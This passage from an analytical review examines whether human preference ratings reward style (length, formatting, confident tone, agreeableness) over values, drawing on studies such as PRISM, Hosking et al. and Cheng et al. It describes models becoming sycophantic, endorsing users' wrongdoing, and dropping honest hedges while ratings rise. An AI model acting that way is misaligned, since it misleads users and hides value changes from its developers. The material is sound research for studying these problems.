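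These simple comparisons of frequency can't show that people were rewarding the list itself, because a long answer has more room for a list and a stronger model may format more. The PRISM regression held length and model constant, and lists and headings were still associated with 1.93 more points.

Zhang and colleagues devised a cleaner test, similar to the rewrite test. They took answers with a given feature, removed it, and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4 chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of these pairs, counting ties as half. But they ran the test only on automated judges, so it doesn't show how strongly people would react to bold type alone.

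### Where the length effect looks small

Length is the strongest single feature in PRISM, yet it predicts individual choices poorly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis in which a language model re-judged existing comparisons by favouring the longer answer. The model's choices matched people's in 57.1% of cases on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with about 50% for guessing.

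That seems like a small advantage, but it could be enough to mask a value change. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 57.1% win rate corresponds to a style term of about 0.29, somewhat less than the 0.4 in the hidden-debt example. If the value term were still −0.2, the new version would win about 52% of comparisons and still look like a slight improvement. (This treats the whole 57.1% as an effect of style, which is generous, since the longer answers may also have been better.)

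In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) report what they call a slight length effect. They compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, and three native speakers judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers. The conditions encouraged more care than those in Wu and Aji's crowd experiment, because annotators gave a spoken reason for each choice and took about five minutes per judgment. Annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.54 (a slightly different version of the measure).

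However, this "slight" bias seems to be at least as large as the averages for Chatbot Arena and PRISM when two answers clearly differ in length. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words, and Watts and colleagues found people slightly more biased than GPT-4. More careful raters don't seem to have removed the bias.

The preference for longer answers weakened when the difference in length exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers were gibberish, because many models write poorly in these languages. If so, raters noticed when extra length came with an obvious loss of quality. That is only limited evidence that they would notice a value change, which is usually harder to see than gibberish.

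### Do longer answers simply contain more?

These raters may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, which often say more. A 50-word answer to one of Wu and Aji's questions leaves out things that a 100-word answer can include, and they note that the judging criteria mentioned level of detail. PRISM answers were so short that many people might reasonably have wanted more, as the written requests suggest.

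*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The researchers generated outputs meant to differ in quality, and in 99.3% of comparisons the better output was also longer. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time. So they didn't always pick the longer one, but the figure can't show whether length or quality guided their choices. In a follow-up, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones. This didn't isolate length either, because the new versions might also contain more useful analysis.

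Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, similarly expect longer and more confident answers to win some votes against equally informative ones on the French voting site. They consider this effect hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer, and add that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

The defence explains part of the length effect. It doesn't explain why crowd workers preferred 100-word answers with major errors to correct 50-word answers, unless they failed to notice the errors. It is also less convincing for PRISM's comparisons between two answers from the same model, although one answer could still contain more than the other.

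Even if this defence is right, useful content can still mask a value change. In the hidden-debt example, a rater can sensibly reward the repayment tips, but those tips still help the new version win even though it ignores the husband.

This also makes length hard to correct for. If a developer makes all answers equally short, the comparison may lose some of the substance that raters were right to reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length across the board can remove informative content. For example, an editor shortening the old version's answer about the debt might well cut the sentence about the husband's fair claim to know, which is the clearest sign of the value that changed.

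## Confident tone

Participants in the PRISM study judged longer answers to be more factual, but nobody checked whether they were. Confident wording may also make answers seem more factual, and researchers studying that effect did check the facts.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what an overall rating captures. Crowd workers checked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. A separate group rated the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

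The workers also had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities, in what looks like a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

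In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five models answer similar prompts, either normally or with one of four extra instructions. Two of the instructions were to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The other two were to use simple words, as if for a child, and to use the technical language of an expert.

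Crowd workers who couldn't see these instructions marked errors in the 1,500 resulting answers. The researchers asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A different group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

| Extra instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
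|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The crowd reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in normal answers, a little over half as often in cautious ones, and only an eleventh as often in assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowd would conclude that the assertive instruction had halved the rate of factual errors, but the researchers' marks show no drop. The pattern was similar for answers that misreported something in the prompt. The crowd found this in 2.6% of assertive answers and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers found it in 19.3% and 14.6%. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd reported.

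The researchers checked about 60 answers per condition, so their percentages are rough. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers, which doesn't show that assertive answers were less accurate. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased.

A bigger problem is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the experiment doesn't compare the same claims in two tones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although the table leaves refusals out. But a difference in content can't easily explain why the crowd reported more errors in cautious answers when the researchers found fewer.

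Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. Their wording may also have contributed to the correlation, because they asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and raters could hardly call an answer persuasive without thinking it fairly good.

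They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Command had also been trained on preference scores, using a different method. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The comparison is better evidence that a model can get high ratings without sounding especially assertive.

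### Do raters like certainty or dislike doubt?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in public preference datasets. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty, and they slightly preferred plain statements to both. These differences are small, but a reward model trained on this kind of data gave plain wording a much higher average score (4.03) than wording that expressed certainty (0.82) or doubt (−1.86).

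This fits Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the cautious instruction produced the worst-rated answers and the assertive one raised quality scores only slightly.

Plain statements may do well because readers already take them as confident. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, 25 participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. A new version of a model can therefore sound much surer than the old one just by leaving out "I think", a change that a reviewer could easily overlook.

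The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar game with bilingual participants. The participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in Japanese. Testing only with English-speaking raters could therefore give a wrong estimate of how a change in hedging will affect people who use the model in other languages.

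### Trust when accuracy stays the same

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept a model's answers fixed and varied the explanations. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Each explanation included a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was long, short or limited to that statement.

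People's confidence rose with each step in stated certainty. The researchers report Bayes factors above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it didn't. Some of the unsure explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so their content differed too. In the shortest versions, only the stated certainty changed.

Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them recognise correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. The result was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%.

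*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a cue that the chatbot's confidence was high or low. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers averaged 3.77 with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the cue affected perceived accuracy as much as actual correctness did.

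Both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the cues were labels or percentages under the answer rather than changes in its wording, and participants didn't have to act on what they read. The effect could be larger or smaller when the whole answer is worded confidently.

### When confidence is useful

Like other style cues, confidence can be a fair signal of quality if a model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right.

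Several experiments support this. In another version of the trivia game, the AI hedged only its wrong answers, and participants learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Participants made the right choice 97% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's stated certainty matched its internal probability of being right, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all of the AI partner's wrong turns and no others cut people's acceptance of wrong turns from 59% to 34%, with little effect on correct turns.

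But models' wording often doesn't match their accuracy. According to the research that *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews, hedges don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty on exam questions, 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. (They tested the 2024 version, so current models may do better.)

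People also need feedback to learn whether a model's confidence is a reliable sign that it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants with a helpful record were more persuasive than those with an unhelpful one only when participants had received feedback. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants lost more trust after learning that a confident answer was wrong than after learning that an unsure one was. Raters who pick an answer and move on to the next prompt usually don't find out whether it was right.

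*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people saw refusals as less confident than made-up answers, and that an AI's occasional refusals didn't make its definite answers seem more confident. A model that admits doubt could therefore lose votes for doing so without gaining any for its definite answers.

### Admitting doubt as a value

The certainty expressed in an answer is part of its substance, and how readily a model admits doubt is part of the model's honesty. If a new version no longer hedges where it should across many prompts, its values have changed, even if its factual claims are the same.

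Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. The old version hedges 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong, so only 5 of its 80 unhedged answers are wrong, or about 6%. The new version gives the same answers without hedging any of them, so 20% of its unhedged answers are wrong. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a reader who trusts unhedged answers will be misled more than three times as often.

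Raters who dislike hedges and don't check facts would prefer the new version on those 20 questions and see no difference on the other 80. These raters reward the loss of honesty, so style doesn't have to offset it as it did in the hidden-debt example.

A model may hedge less because it has become less honest or because it has become more accurate. To tell which, a developer has to check how often its unhedged answers are right, which a win rate doesn't measure.

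*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more broadly that preference training teaches models to produce what looks like knowledge, because raters reward it. The argument is philosophical, not experimental. Zhou and colleagues' data partly support it, since raters penalised hedges, but don't show that raters reward emphatic certainty.

### Contested moral questions

Many moral questions have no agreed answer to check a model's confidence against. Suppose a user asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. A model could answer, "Choose the care home. You have your own life to live." It could also add that many people think children owe their parents more than this. Leaving that out makes the answer more confident and removes the sign that other positions exist, so it is a change of substance under the rewrite test.

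Such signs can affect people's judgments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from Reddit, then showed some of them how Reddit users had divided on each one. This raised the share of judgments that people reversed or held less confidently from 5.3% to 15.9%. It also made other people more confident. The study concerns other people's opinions rather than AI answers, but it suggests that when an answer hides a disagreement, readers miss information they would have used.

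The claim that a confident tone makes a moral position seem sounder is an inference from experiments on factual answers, which measured perceived errors, perceived accuracy and trust.

In the closest test, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each saw a picture, a short scenario, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers put errors into most of the explanations and varied the tone by swapping words, such as "might" for "definitely".

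| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to find fault with the reasoning, but no more likely to agree with the verdict. The percentages appear to include explanations without errors, where any reported error is a false alarm, so part of the drop may be a general reluctance to object. The result is some evidence for the inference if a position seems sounder when people see fewer faults in the argument for it, but evidence against it if a position seems sounder only when more people accept it.

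*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) shows that people can find the same moral advice more or less plausible depending on who they believe gave it. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who believed it was from ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.79 for those who believed it was from a human moral adviser. However, the researchers varied the stated source of the advice and did not vary its tone.

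Park and colleagues also found that participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. Confident wording had its strongest effect on these omissions. The new version's answer about the hidden debt also leaves out the husband's interests, though the parallel is loose because a missing consideration differs from a missing step in an argument.

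## Agreeableness

A Reddit user once asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. Another user replied that it was, because visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for not providing bins. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, print both replies as an example of sycophancy. (They are a different group from Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed PRISM.)

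GPT-4o's reply is the friendlier of the two, but it also endorses what the author did. A model can approve of a user's conduct while disagreeing with what the user says. The version of the paper published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you". Such endorsement is common. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong, 11 models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average.

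Warmth and endorsement often come together, so an experiment has to vary them separately to find out which one people reward. For the hidden debt, that would take four answers, such as these invented ones:

| Tone | Endorses hiding the debt | Disapproves of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Oh, that sounds so hard. You're right to keep this to yourself." | "Oh, that sounds so hard. But hiding it isn't fair on him." |
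| Neutral | "Keeping the debt private is justified." | "Concealing the debt is unfair to your husband." |

### Opposite verdicts in the same style

For an experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose four Reddit conflicts in which the community had found against the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. They used GPT-4o's original answers as the ones endorsing the poster. They then had GPT-4o write answers with the opposite verdict, using the arguments of the human reply but the style of its own answers. GPT-4o also rewrote every answer in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there", while keeping the content the same.

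This produced four answers to each conflict. Each of 804 participants imagined that they had written one of the posts, then read one answer and rated it. Since the endorsing and disapproving answers shared a style, a difference in their ratings should mostly reflect the verdict and the reasons for it.

The published paper includes two more experiments, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. One reused the neutral answers and varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written them. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

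| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

People rated endorsing answers higher than disapproving ones, even though the endorsing answers made them less willing to apologise or make amends. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the AI's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more after endorsing answers than after disapproving ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

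In the live chat, the 9% gain was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random participant from the endorsing group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% win rate assumed in the hidden-debt example for an appealing style with unchanged values.

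The friendly tone had no significant effect on rated quality, on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict. If participants had only been rewarding friendliness, friendly answers should have scored higher whatever their verdict. This is good evidence that people don't prefer agreeable answers only for their friendly tone.

Tone may still matter. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the experiment could have missed an effect of tone on quality about half as large as the effect of endorsement. It also tested only one kind of warmth, the casual intimacy of a close friend, which some people may find odd in a machine. Tactful or sympathetic wording could have a different effect.

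Tone did matter for trust in the AI's integrity, which endorsement raised less when the answer was friendly. If neutral tone is the regression's baseline, as the reported averages suggest, endorsement raised this trust by 0.61 points in a neutral tone and by only 0.04 in a friendly one. People would then see a friendly AI as about equally principled whether it criticized or flattered them. But the interval for this difference (−0.57) only just excludes zero, and the two versions of the paper report different results. The preprint gives −0.57 for people's intention to use the AI again and −0.63 for trust in its integrity.

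Another experiment varied tone and agreement independently. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their position or kept a balanced one, and whose tone was either complimentary or neutral. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's (2026) summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, agreement increased trust when it came without flattery.

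This fits the finding that people reward more than a pleasant manner, but the complimentary manner involved content as well as tone. When someone worried about safety, one such chatbot replied that the concern showed they were "a responsible consumer". That is a favourable claim about the user, which counts as substance under the rewrite test.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as implicit approval. Their results therefore can't show how much of the difference is a reward for approval and how much is a penalty for disapproval.

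### Who seems objective

In the live experiment, the endorsing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving chatbot did.

Participants don't seem to have held this against the endorsing chatbot. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether participants' written impressions described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. 7% of impressions of the endorsing chatbot did, compared with 8% for the disapproving one, and the difference isn't significant. The *Science* version states that participants "frequently" called sycophantic models objective, but 7% seems too low to call frequent. The count misses anyone who thought the chatbot was objective but didn't mention it.

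Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured perceived bias more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

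Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The second rating is understandable, since the researchers had told those chatbots to take the opposing side. But the validating chatbots also took a side, and participants apparently didn't count that as bias when they shared it. A developer who asks users whether a new version is biased could therefore be reassured just because it agrees with them more.

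The third experiment separated validation from argument. Some chatbots presented facts about the topic, while others only validated or only disagreed. People's attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from validation. Enjoyment ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how a chatbot affects people's opinions. "Validation" in this experiment can include both warmth and endorsement, so the result doesn't show which of these people enjoyed.

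### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with three sets of instructions. They also tested it without any, for comparison with the ordinary chatbot that most users start with. The objective persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona was instructed to validate the user and criticise only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was instructed to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

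All four personas answered 53 to 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly. They differed more in a test where a user with a mistaken view repeatedly challenged the model's answers. In another test, the personas judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side, and the researchers counted how often a persona told both sides they were not at fault.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the personas. Participants rated the AI on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each persona scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

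| Persona | Correct under pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it 0.52 points less than the default. A developer who replaced the default with the objective persona would get a model that gives in to pressure much less often but receives lower ratings.

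Participants had little chance to see that the objective persona was more accurate, because the accuracy scores come from separate tests and the policy topics have no agreed answers. So they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may also have lost little by preferring the other personas. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the personas on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between personas.

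The instructions changed the personas' manner as well as their willingness to agree. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective persona expressed it. The distinction matters because a developer could make the criticism warmer without making the model agree more. The result for trust in the friendly critic suggests that this might help, though the same experiment found no such benefit for rated quality.

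### Whether people want more endorsement

The table also suggests that more sycophancy does not always win more approval. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic. On three sets of questions, the default gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

With about 50 people per persona, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a gain of a fifth of a point. Conlon and Schwardmann had a much larger sample of 1,510 participants, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they talked to a chatbot with an ordinary level of sycophancy, and before others to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. They didn't know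 which was which.

The second chatbot was clearly more sycophantic. On average, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary one. Participants rated the second chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a small random group of them. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but none of them suggests that people want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level people like best.

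They add that people may still like sycophancy up to that level. Their experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, so it can't contradict the finding that people rate critics lower. Most of the decisions also had little to do with whether the participant was a good person. Someone who wants help with an investment has a reason to prefer useful information, while someone who has fallen out with a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend was wrong.

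Together, these studies suggest that approval rises as a model moves from criticising users to endorsing them about as much as current models do, and then levels off. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested five levels of validation directly, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". People noticed the increase in sycophancy, but their trust and the competence they perceived didn't consistently rise with it. They found critical answers the least warm, but beyond the lower levels, more validation generally didn't make answers seem warmer. In conflicts about personal relationships, perceived warmth rose again at the highest level, so the levelling off may depend on the subject.

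*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people preferred a sycophantic AI even to a neutral one. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the other participants to explain their choice by saying that the AI understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Warmth could make people feel understood as easily as endorsement could.

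These results don't rule out that people reward extra sycophancy in everyday use. The A/B tests that favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 are a reason for caution.

Even if people mildly dislike extra sycophancy, ratings can still hide it. Conlon and Schwardmann also varied the underlying model, and people rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o. Their regression assumes the two effects add, so it predicts that a company's ratings would still rise by about 0.1 points if it switched to the newer model while also making it more sycophantic. The gain from switching models would outweigh the penalty for sycophancy, but that gain comes from everything people preferred about GPT-5.2, not just its style.

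The small fall in ratings is also a poor guide to how much the chatbot's influence changed. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03. The share of supporting arguments predicted this influence best, followed by agreement and then flattery. A reviewer who checks a new version only for flattery could therefore miss the part of sycophancy that most affects decisions.

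### When raters reward the value change

Unlike length, agreeing with the user is part of the value change. A model that starts telling users they are right across many conflicts has changed how much weight it gives the other people involved. Raters who score its responses higher because they enjoy being told they are right are rewarding that change.

The formula for the hidden debt shows what follows. Suppose the new version also tells the user that she is right to keep the debt from her husband. Raters may mind that it disregards his interests, as in the original example, or they may not care, or they may like the approval. If they like it, the weight on regard for the husband becomes negative, and the value term adds to the new version's score. With invented weights of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the same style term of 0.4, the new version's win rates are:

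| Raters' reaction to the value change | Style matched | New version also has the more appealing style |
|---|---|---|
| They mind it | 45% | 55% |
| They don't care | 50% | 60% |
| They like it | 55% | 65% |

Matching the style of the two answers exposes a value change only when raters dislike it. If they like it, the new version still wins after matching, and the change looks like an improvement to the developer. Similarly, raters who dislike hedges reward a model that stops admitting doubt, even though it has become less honest.

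Style can still hide the change from reviewers. A new version that endorses users more will often sound warmer too, so a team may attribute its higher ratings to the friendlier tone. The experiment with matched verdicts suggests that this explanation would often be wrong.

More attentive raters wouldn't necessarily help, since reading an endorsement carefully can make a person like it more. Whether the answer is about the rater's own conduct may matter more. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated answers about their own conduct or about a person they were imagining themselves to be. The Reddit users who judged the original conflicts were outsiders, and they sided against the posters whom GPT-4o supported. A hired rater who reads someone else's conversation is also an outsider and may give more thought to the other person in the conflict. If so, users' thumbs-up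 ratings would favour endorsement more than outside raters' judgments do, but none of these experiments compared the two groups' ratings of the same answers.

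## How much ratings respond to ethical content

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, every prompt was a moral conflict and every answer took a side. Most preference data has less ethical content. For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues had five annotators label the main value in each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic gathered to train helpful and harmless assistants. Two categories concerned with finding and sharing information covered 68% of the sample. The well-being and peace category covered 5.9%, and the justice and rights category covered 3.1%.

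These percentages describe what the conversations are about. They don't show whether the two answers in a pair differ in values, or whether raters respond to such differences.

### Letting the data suggest the features

Many of the studies described so far began with a cue that the researchers already suspected, such as length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a three-step method for finding differences between answers without specifying in advance what to look for.

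The researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, which cancels out much of what the answers share, such as their topic. People can't interpret the resulting numbers directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It has 32 features for each dataset but uses only about four per pair, which encourages each feature to capture one recognisable kind of difference.

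Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses this description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values.

Finally, they relate each feature to people's choices with a logistic regression:

P(rater picks A) = σ(*α* + *β*·*z* + *γ*·*ℓ*)

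Here *z* is how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, and *ℓ* is the difference in word count. The researchers convert *β* into percentage points of win rate. A result of +10 means that, for answers of equal length, an answer wins 10 points more often when it shows more of the feature than its rival, compared with when it shows less.

The features predict choices fairly well, achieving on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, 60% of the reasons that raters gave for their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. But in HH-RLHF the features achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement, so they miss much of what those raters responded to. With only 32 features, the method can also miss a value difference that appears in very few pairs. Like the PRISM regression, it finds associations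 that may not be causes.

### Style and values in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Besides HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), they used Community Alignment, in which a model wrote the answers to reflect diverse values, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. The Reddit dataset contains human-written comments ranked by upvotes. AI judges supplied most of the labels in the last dataset, the Tülu 3 mixture, so it is weak evidence about human raters. The table lists one style feature and one feature with ethical or political content from each dataset.

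| Dataset | Style feature | Win rate (points) | Content feature | Win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone, no profanity | +14 | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
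| PKU-SafeRLHF | Brief reply without explanation | −28 | Explains how to commit or conceal wrongdoing | −30 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | Gives cautionary or corrective advice | 0 |
| Tülu 3 | No headings, lists or bold type | −13 | Fulfils requests that break content rules | +10 |

Style affects ratings in every dataset, and content also affects them in most. Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF clearly reject harmful answers, which is evidence that people notice more than presentation. The PKU-SafeRLHF feature about concealing wrongdoing is the closest match to the hidden-debt example. However, a safety dataset draws raters' attention to harm, and hiding a debt from a husband is milder than many of the requests in such data, so raters comparing everyday advice might react less strongly.

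The datasets also contradict each other. HH-RLHF raters prefer answers that decline harmful requests, while Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favor informal language, but PRISM raters rate it poorly. Many developers mix these datasets and so train on conflicting preferences. The result may depend on the proportions they use.

The dilution problem also applies here, since even a strong reaction to content may affect few comparisons. The HH-RLHF feature about violent or illegal requests appears in 9% of pairs, while the formatting feature appears in 45% of Chatbot Arena pairs.

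### Pairs that hardly differ in stance

Bhatia and colleagues wanted to know why training on standard preference data had changed their models' stances so little. They searched HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by an AI judge, for conversations on the same topics as their test questions. GPT-4o estimated stance probabilities for each answer, as it had for the models' own answers. The researchers then measured the distance between the probabilities for the two answers in each pair.

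For most pairs, the distance in stance between the preferred and rejected answers was very small. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the answers differ mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. Their measurement supports the claim that the answers differ little in stance, but it doesn't cover style. For that, they cite earlier audits, including those by Obi and colleagues and by Movva and colleagues. The measurement also covers only 11 public topics. Two answers can take the same position on immigration and still differ in honesty or in concern for other people.

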